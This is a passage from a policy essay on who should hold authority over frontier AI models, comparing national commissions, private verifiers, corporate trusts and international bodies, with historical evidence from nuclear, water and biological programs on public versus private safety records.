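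Courts could still overturn an unlawful approval. The Regulatory Review considers a case in which a president pushes the NRC to license reactors too fast, and concludes that judges would hold the agency to its statutory duty of "adequate protection", but probably only after the license was granted. A late ruling could take a model off the company's servers, but it would be useless if the company had already published the weights.

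*Slaughter* also helps the company. If it cannot persuade five commissioners, it now needs to persuade only the person who can fire them. Such lobbying would turn political control into a route for industry capture.

Congress probably could not give a private verifier final authority. The Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to help federal agencies as long as the agency keeps control of the decision, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The verifier's refusal would therefore last only as long as officials supported it. It would be more useful against the developer, provided that the law stopped the developer from trying other verifiers until one approved. A simple rule would require that a refusal go on file with the agency and that any later verifier answer it in writing.

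The trustees and the foundation's directors hold private posts, so a president cannot dismiss them. They are the best protected of the custodians, but they have authority over only one company and no public power. As in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a private custodian can keep its own company from taking part in something, though the company suffers for it, but it cannot stop the government from finding another supplier.

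A trust is strongest against its own management before a crisis, when it can choose cautious directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Employees who hold shares would face the same question, and OpenAI's employees decided the outcome when its board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

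### Who gave the custodian its authority?

The majority in *Slaughter* objected to independent bodies on democratic grounds. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove officials, so voters have no control over officials whom no president can remove. The Court added that agencies freed from the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

The best answer is to separate the choice of how much risk to accept from the judgment about whether a particular model exceeds it. Elected legislators should make the choice, since it is a matter of values, and they can make it in advance and in public. The judgment is closer to a jury's finding of fact, and letting the president fire the people who make it would not make it more democratic. Hadfield and Clark use this division to defend private regulators, but their own example blurs it, because an expert group that decides what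 counts as "high confidence" also decides how much risk the public will bear. To keep that choice, a legislature would have to set a numerical threshold.

Elected politicians can also keep a right to overrule the custodian, as long as they have to do it openly. Britain's Treasury can take over interest-rate decisions from the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances, but it must lay an order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. A similar rule for AI would preserve democratic control by letting a government release a model against the custodian's advice in an emergency, but ministers would have to put their names to the decision.

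This answer does not work for a corporate trust. Trustees who elect one another have no mandate from anyone, and Anthropic wrote the purpose they serve. This is a minor problem while they can only restrain their own company, because the law still applies to whatever they allow, but it would become a serious one if a government accepted a trust's approval in place of public rules.

### Who pays the verifier?

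A verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. Hadfield and Clark accept this objection and give two examples. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of securities and had no formal government oversight, gave high ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. Inadequate public supervision of Boeing's safety work preceded the two crashes of its 737 MAX. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulation works only if a well-funded government checks the regulators and actually revokes licenses.

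California's ban on fees that depend on the result deals with only part of the problem, because a verifier on a flat fee still wants the client to come back next year. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that changing who chooses and pays the auditor makes a difference. When factories hired their own pollution auditors, as was usual, reported emissions clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

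*Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of competing regulators and AI companies, found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can be a mistake. Companies learn to behave well when regulators are watching closely, so regulators earn fewer bounties and stop investing in better tests. In the model, paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found works better.

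A lottery would take away the developer's choice of verifier, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to keep costs down and encourage new methods. For frontier models the loss seems acceptable, since five developers would not make much of a market anyway. Verifiers could instead compete for a place in the lottery. The agency could give each one a model with deliberately hidden flaws and drop the verifiers that found the fewest.

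## The case for international custodians

A commission or trust can restrain developers in only one country. If it refuses a dangerous model, a laboratory abroad can train a similar one, which gives the government at home a reason to overrule the refusal. Supporters of an international custodian hope to remove that reason with a treaty that binds rival states to the same rules. An American president could not dismiss the custodian's staff, a protection that American commissions lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but could still withdraw from the treaty.

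Governments have tried once to put a dangerous technology under a world authority, when they negotiated over atomic energy from 1946 to 1949. Several proposals for AI borrow from that attempt or from the institutions that came after it.

### The atomic plan of 1946

In early 1946, a committee led by the American diplomat Dean Acheson, with technical advisers under David Lilienthal, worked out how an international body might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, released that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every dangerous part of the industry. It would mine all uranium and thorium, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles, and build and operate the plants that produce bomb material. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would learn of any new danger first. Countries could run smaller reactors themselves under license,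 using fuel leased from the Authority in a form unsuitable for bombs.

The advisers chose ownership because they thought inspection alone would fail. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out where the ore is going, whereas if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is itself a violation. Under such a rule, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none would gain a big lead by seizing those on its own soil. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the advisers expected a country that seized a plant to need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons.

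President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He thought the warning might be as short as three months, so he added swift punishment for violators and proposed that no country be able to veto it in the Security Council. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any weakening of the veto and proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then settle the controls.

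The dispute over the order of steps was at least as serious as the one over the veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when controls were working, and it never said exactly when that would be. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let foreigners into its mines and give up its own program while the Americans kept their monopoly for an unknown time. Under the Soviet plan, the United States, which had sent most of its wartime army home, would have had to destroy its main military advantage in return for a promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not force a great power to join. The talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build one had ranged from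 five to 25 years, which may have encouraged Washington to insist on its own terms.

Wu finds that the technical advisers left politics aside, the diplomats then treated the technical design as beyond argument, and hardly anyone in Washington asked what Moscow could accept. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 study of the same episode, warns that radical schemes for control can attract broad but tenuous and cynical support. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It points out that the same two rivals later accepted limits on their missiles in the SALT agreements, which required much less of them.

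### Inspecting, licensing and building

The Authority proposed in 1946 would have done three jobs that people now conflate as "international custody": inspecting other people's work, licensing the safer part of it, and doing the most dangerous part itself. A corrupt inspector can overlook a violation or leak secrets, and a corrupt licensor can favor its friends, but only a body that does the dangerous work itself possesses the technology.

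In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides AI oversight between national and international institutions. National governments would handle licensing. An International AI Agency would set common safety standards, check that countries applied them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The AI agency would start by comparing companies' promises with their conduct, then monitor chips remotely, and only later visit data centers.

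The agency would get its leverage from a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to sell the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work better for chips than for nuclear equipment. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Buyers also cannot stockpile chips for long, because each generation soon goes out of date.

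Belfield's fourth institution would be a US-led partnership of allied democracies and AI companies that would train frontier AI together, much as the United States and its allies developed the F-35 fighter. Allies would contribute money, electricity, researchers and chipmaking machines. Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private project and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to the American project on security against theft, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and Belfield admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

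### A satellite consortium as a model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from a commercial precedent. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested money, shared the returns and hired companies to build the equipment. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. For some of those decisions, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 percent if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

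Intelsat took two years to set up and had global coverage by 1969. The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because including it would make China less likely to join. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt.

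The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would let members train a model with more than 10^27 operations only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project itself could build such systems, and eventually superintelligence. It could not make an AI loyal to a single country or person, and it would promise well-behaved non-members not to use AI against their sovereignty. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

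### Could the allies stop the United States?

Under the plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train very large models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Companies could buy some of it but could not vote.

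Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, and other countries have bought all the shares that were for sale. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The eight other founders, all allies, could supply them with 0.3 to spare if they all agreed. If one founder with an average share of 1.9 points refused, the United States would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from the rest of the world, which holds 33 percent. Any four of the eight could block the motion together, however the rest of the world voted, because it needs six of the nine founders and would have only five.

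If companies buy the whole 23 percent and their nonvoting shares do not count toward the total, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and passes the two-thirds test alone. Only the founders' test would then restrain it, and the draft treaty's voting clause omits that test. Another government that signed the draft as written might have no say in decisions that need a two-thirds vote.

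The allies' votes would also let them block decisions, but even together they could not outvote the United States to make it stop something it was already doing. Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips.

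The allies would have their best chance of getting such terms before they signed. American developers depend on Dutch machines and Asian factories, and the allies could threaten to withhold access to them or to build a rival project. Belfield doubts that they could keep up this pressure for long, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China.

### The first project as a world government

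Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains why the votes might matter so much. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and by default that would be the project's own board. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the board might soon command systems that could run nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and keep anyone else from catching up. The board would then in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned that. Forethought does not treat this as certain, since progress might slow or competitors might soon catch up.

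If the project could gain political power, the choice of who runs it is a constitutional question. Forethought thinks a government should lead because company boards aren't designed to hold political power. Several governments would be safer than one, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian, and they should all be democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part.

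The arrangement should also be temporary, because people will understand the problem better later and could use AGI to help design something permanent. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country that could create millions of digital citizens could outvote everyone else.

Forethought claims only that the scenario makes these features more desirable. The case for several governments is the strongest part, but the proposed shares weaken it. If the United States became authoritarian, its partners could refuse to deploy a model, but Washington would still win every ordinary vote. The survey is weaker support for excluding most of humanity, because it measures what people told pollsters rather than how their governments would use such power.

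### One laboratory, or none

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single global laboratory that alone could train models using more than about 10^24 operations. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs everywhere else. Researchers would work in isolation from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

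The proposal leaves political feasibility aside and contains no voting rules. *Taking control* (2023), which builds on it, says the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. Without rules on who can appoint and remove the directors, that oversight is only an aspiration.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that nobody build superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1,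 a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations to train.

The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would restrict some research too, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. Inspectors would check compliance with the research restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. People could still use existing models.

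| Proposal | Inspects | Licenses | Builds | Place of the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Authority, 1946 | Yes | Safer reactors | All dangerous plants | Soviet Union invited |
| IAEA and NPT for AI | Yes | No, governments do | No | China probably outside |
| Allied partnership | No | No | Yes | China outside |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes | Large training runs | Yes | China may join, not as a founder |
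| MAGIC | Members check one another | No, larger runs elsewhere are illegal | Yes, alone | China could be a sponsor |
| Halt treaty | Yes | Medium training runs | No | China a joint leader |

### What inspectors could find

The 16-chip rule follows the reasoning of 1946. Any large cluster outside a monitored facility would be a violation, whatever its use. Small clusters would do little harm on their own, because sixteen H100s would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

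A large hidden cluster is a much bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI treaties, relies on a finding that inspectors could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but warns that the figure comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. A facility of that size would need about three days to perform 10^24 operations and almost eight years to perform 10^27. Detection at that scale might be enough to enforce Forethought's limit for some years, until algorithms improved. It would be far too weak to enforce a halt unless inspectors could also find much smaller sites, which the analysis does not rule out.

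Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would combine sales records with electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise visits, and that a cheat would first have to get thousands of chips past the few companies that make them. That would make a large secret project difficult from the day the treaty takes effect, but the coalition would still have to find the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what anyone would do after finding a violation. Baruch proposed punishing violations without allowing a veto, which contributed to his plan's failure.

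### Speed, China and deadlock

International bodies usually develop slowly. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its members did not agree on a model for thorough inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that the AI institutions could take years or decades to build, and suggests starting with joint testing by national AI safety institutes. Intelsat was set up faster because few countries negotiated, the United States was in a hurry, and the founders postponed the hardest questions. Forethought concedes that talks over AGI might take longer, because the allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty text to have ready if a crisis changes leaders' minds.

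A project meant to keep a lead in AI can do without China, and excluding China keeps secrets safer and makes agreement easier. Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage. A halt to AI development, however, would be almost useless without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even a joint US-Chinese pause would last only a couple of years if other countries carried on.

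Leaving China out could also provoke the race that an international project is supposed to calm. Belfield answers that American export controls already deny China advanced chips, while the Secure Chips Agreement would offer a way to get them back. Forethought would give China cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. But China's free shares would come to slightly under 1 percent of the total, just short of what a country needs for a board seat, so it would have to buy more to get one. More seriously, China could not enforce the promise to respect its sovereignty if the project became as powerful as Forethought fears. The Soviet Union objected similarly to America's promise to destroy its own bombs.

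The harm from deadlock depends on the body's job. If the members of a project to build AI cannot agree to deploy a model, it stays unused, which is usually safe as long as no rival is close behind. If an inspection agency cannot agree that a country has cheated, the country keeps receiving chips. In a halt led by two powers, deadlock would leave the ban in force but could stop them from lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. Intelsat's 60-day rule, which let a smaller majority decide after a delay, is a partial remedy. It worked among allies arguing about contracts and launches, but a great power would be unlikely to accept it on a question of survival.

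### The greatest concentration of power

A world body that succeeded might be the most dangerous custodian. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned against giving one agency a total monopoly over atomic energy, and left research and the safer reactors to individual countries. MAGIC would let others develop specialised AI, such as medical imaging, but nobody outside it could build a rival to its general models. Kokotajlo's objection to secret AGI projects would also apply, because MAGIC's secrecy would leave a small group to judge its own work while everyone else waited.

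Forethought gives an argument against its own proposal. It thinks that a private company is the kind of developer least likely to end up governing the world, because its government could take control of it. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or cutting off chip supplies. But few outsiders could restrain a coalition that included the whole chip industry and most of the strongest militaries.

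The reply is that the members would restrain one another. Each would fear the others and insist on safeguards, and Forethought thinks that leaders who want to be dictators are rare enough in democracies that most members would resist one. The kill switches and divided weights would give those members some power to do so. The time limit is less reassuring. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought admits that an AGI project might increase American dominance instead, and the United States would then have much less reason to renegotiate.

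A halt would avoid part of the danger, since no council would have a superior model to use against everyone else. Enforcing it would still require wide powers to monitor computing and research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse such verification tools. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they expect the risk to be lower than if the present race continues. An agency that only inspected would be the least dangerous of these bodies, but it would depend most on governments to act on its findings.

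### Official views in 2026

Officials and executives showed little interest in giving an international body more than the power to inspect. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether. The same month, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI over American opposition, but the panel can only study and report. Sam Altman told the summit that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, an idea he had raised in 2023, but such an agency would leave OpenAI free to keep building its own systems.

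The larger plans would all fail without the United States, which has most of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Forethought has become more hesitant about its own project because it now considers it more likely that AI will improve itself less dramatically than it had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what its makers intend.

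## Are dangerous technologies safer in government hands?

Every proposal to give frontier models to a public body, national or international, assumes that the body's staff would handle them at least as carefully as a company does. No government has run a frontier developer, so the evidence must come from other hazardous work. Some of it is statistical and comes from industries where thousands of public and private operators do the same job under the same rules. The rest comes from the history of a few nuclear and biological programs, whose worst possible accidents were closer in scale to what people fear from AI.

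### Public and private operators under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private operators obeyed two American environmental laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for the operator's size and past violations, the income and makeup of the local population, the state and the year.

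Public operators did worse than private ones on every measure. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely to be out of compliance with clean-air rules and 20 percent more likely to have a high-priority violation, which usually means exceeding a pollution limit, often persistently. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29 percent more violations of testing and reporting rules.

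The absolute gaps are small. In a given year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance and about 5 percent had a high-priority violation, so each gap is roughly one percentage point. A public water utility could expect about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one more every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to all the facilities that report to the federal government, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public power plants and water utilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal, so the study is weak evidence about a national AI laboratory.

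Konisky and Teodoro's explanation may matter more for AI than their numbers. A company that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers. The manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected politicians to raise water rates, and voters may punish them for it. The city also has less to lose by breaking the rule, because it has no shareholders and seldom has a competitor. The regulator has little to threaten a city with. The residents the law is meant to protect end up paying any fine, and nobody can close the only waterworks in town. Regulators may also sympathise with fellow public servants, and public bodies have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

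The evidence on punishment itself is weaker. Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the clean-air rules than a private one, a gap of about five percentage points. They were also slightly less likely to impose any sanction on public polluters, or to take formal action against public water utilities, but those gaps could be due to chance. Chance matters even though, as Konisky and Teodoro point out, their data cover nearly every recorded violation rather than a sample. It still affects which plants break a rule in a given year and which inspector handles the violation.

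If the explanation is right, any plan that combines a government laboratory with a licensing agency has a problem. The agency could threaten to keep a company's model off the market, but no fine it imposed would matter to a national laboratory working on the president's main priority, and it would be opposing its own government. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

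Kosec and Wallsten (2005), in *Public or Private Drinking Water?*, covered every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and found little difference between public and private ones. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed contaminant limits, while private systems were somewhat more likely to break monitoring and reporting rules. Among systems serving more than 100,000 people, this pattern was reversed. Systems had fewer violations when the same county had others to compare them with, even though they rarely competed for customers. Konisky and Teodoro dispute the conclusion. They argue that the journal version, Wallsten and Kosec's *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (2008), contains several differences by ownership and broadly agrees with their own results.

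*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) also found more health violations at public systems and more reporting violations at private ones. But *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, which covered 52,011 systems from 2010 to 2013, found that private systems did worse on both, especially reporting. Different samples probably explain part of the conflict. Konisky and Teodoro left out every utility serving fewer than 10,000 people, and many of the smallest private systems belong to places such as trailer parks, which have no water engineers.

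All these studies compare systems that may always have differed in other ways. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) followed municipal systems in four states that private companies bought, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, a system had about 1.4 fewer violations, and an index of contaminants fell by 20 percent. The sample averaged only 1.17 violations, so the cities seem to have sold systems in worse than average shape. The buyers were often large companies with more specialists than a small town can employ, so expertise may explain the improvement as well as ownership does. Private systems also tended to charge more.

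For routine rules, ownership makes at most a modest difference, and size and expertise may matter as much. Konisky warned against treating his results as a simple case for privatization. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work.

### Profit and nuclear safety

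Nuclear reactors are a better comparison for AI, because one rare failure can do more harm than thousands of routine ones. From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety for quick profits. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the change in safety at those reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with their old owners. Changes that affected the whole industry would cancel out.

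Safety did not get worse, and it may have improved. An earlier version in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) estimated that the change of ownership reduced unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17 percent, fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. These estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but they ruled out even a moderate increase. The reactors also produced more electricity under their new owners, which gave more time for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity, the improvement was larger and, for shutdowns and enforcement actions, statistically significant.

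The likely reason is that an idle reactor is very expensive. Fuel is cheap and most other costs are fixed, so a reactor that shuts down loses nearly all its income and saves little. A company selling at market prices bears that loss itself, whereas a utility with regulated prices could often charge its customers for replacement power. Maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents some accidents.

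*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) rechecks the result for unplanned shutdowns and power changes. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, Lei and Tsai found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect disappeared when they used only the years before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. This is a serious objection, because a real improvement in management should not depend on two years. Hausman (2019) answered their points in a two-page *Comment* in the same journal issue. The dispute is over whether safety improved, and neither side found that the profit motive had made it worse.

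Most of the sellers were private utilities whose prices state commissions set, so the sales mostly moved reactors from one kind of private owner to another with a stronger profit motive. The study therefore does not test government ownership, but it does bear on Schneier and Sanders's claim that market incentives corrupt AI companies. It shows that a stronger profit motive need not make a dangerous industry less safe, at least when accidents are expensive for the owner and somebody can enforce the rules. Hausman stresses enforcement, because the result depended on a strict regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. It might not hold if the rules became weaker or if a plant were about to close anyway.

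AI companies do not clearly meet either condition. A fault in a reactor tends to shut it down and cut off its income. A model that could help a stranger make a pathogen keeps earning money until somebody notices, and most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers. The effects of competition also seem to vary by country. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) examined nearly every nuclear plant in the world and found that competitive markets were associated with much better reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest gains or none elsewhere. Reliability is not the same as safety, but competition was supposed to make American reactors safer mainly by making them more reliable.

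Incident counts are also misleading because honest operators report more incidents. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations led managers to follow the reporting rules more closely but had no effect on how carefully they ran the plants. Anyone who only counted reports would have concluded that monitoring made the stations more dangerous. Hausman partly avoided this problem by choosing events that are hard to hide, since grid meters record every sudden loss of power. Such data still don't show the risk of a catastrophe.

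### The Navy's reactors

The best safety record for a dangerous technology in government hands probably belongs to Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy that oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), it had 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 combined years of operation across all its reactors. The Navy says the program has never had a reactor accident.

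By law, the office is responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from research to disposal, and it sets its own safety rules. Engineers at a small headquarters write the standards and keep their own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. Private contractors run the laboratories and make the equipment, much as Aschenbrenner imagined for a national AGI project.

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program in 1948, ran it for more than 33 years. He thought operators had to understand why a procedure worked as well as how to carry it out. A new operator still spends 24 weeks studying reactor theory and another 24 weeks training on a working reactor, and has to qualify again after joining a ship. Rickover's engineers built full-sized prototypes of their submarine reactors on land.

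Most of this comes from the program's own account, but there has been some outside checking. After workers and others alleged unsafe conditions, GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, examined the program's two laboratories and its land-based training reactors, though not its ships. It invited more than 4,000 workers to report problems. It also reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged a reactor's fuel. The program had long been exempt from most outside oversight, but its field offices carried out 919 environmental, health and safety audits in three years, and contractors had to report even slight departures from procedure. GAO found some wrongly classified documents but no pattern of using secrecy to hide problems, though it thought secrecy had added to public mistrust.

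A ship with a safe reactor can still sink, however. In 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had triggered a protective shutdown of the reactor, leaving the crew without the power to reach the surface.

The Navy's record of no meltdowns in 7,600 reactor-years is also less conclusive than it may seem. Large commercial reactors in the United States, most of them privately owned, have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy could expect about 1.5 meltdowns over its record, but would still have a 22 percent chance of having none. So the Navy may be safer than private operators, or it may have been equally safe and fairly lucky. Its reactors are also smaller and simpler than those in power stations.

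### The Atomic Energy Commission

Rickover's program grew up inside the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the American nuclear program in 1947 and had a much worse record outside his program. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, explains that the AEC's main jobs were to develop nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety, and that most of the agency's attention and money went to the first two. Only one congressional committee, the 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised the AEC, and the rest of Congress usually accepted the committee's judgment.

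The conflict became public in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core, and at hearings that began in 1972, some AEC researchers testified that they doubted the agency's cooling rules. The AEC had spent years telling the public that nuclear power was safe, so it had a strong reason to dismiss their doubts. Congress split up the agency soon afterwards. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and separate agencies for regulation and energy research began work the following January.

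Nobody even had to persuade the public about the weapons plants, which the AEC owned and companies such as General Electric and DuPont ran. According to Walker, the AEC had about 6,700 employees in 1952 and its contractors had about 135,000, so each government employee had some 20 contract workers to oversee. In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released hundreds of times as much radioactive iodine as later escaped at Three Mile Island, in an experiment to help the military detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. Dozens of Hanford's underground waste tanks have probably leaked, and cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

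### The Soviet record

In the Soviet Union, the state owned all industry, and the accidents were worse. The Mayak plant in the Urals made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. From 1949 its managers dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. On September 29, 1957, a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, spreading fallout over an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved about 10,000 of them away, many only after months, and did not tell them why. The government first admitted the accident in 1989.

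In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter without noting it in the logbook, and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The weapons program violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed, so it could not have let in outside inspectors.

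The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, during a safety test that was running hours late. The operators had disabled some of the safety systems, but the design was also at fault. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another power station in 1983, but nobody had made the danger clear to the operators at Chernobyl. Two workers died that night, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands and are still disputed.

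### Anthrax and smallpox in American laboratories

The Soviet accidents could have been caused by dictatorship rather than state ownership. American government laboratories are a useful check because they worked under a free press and detailed safety rules, yet three lapses at them came to light within a year.

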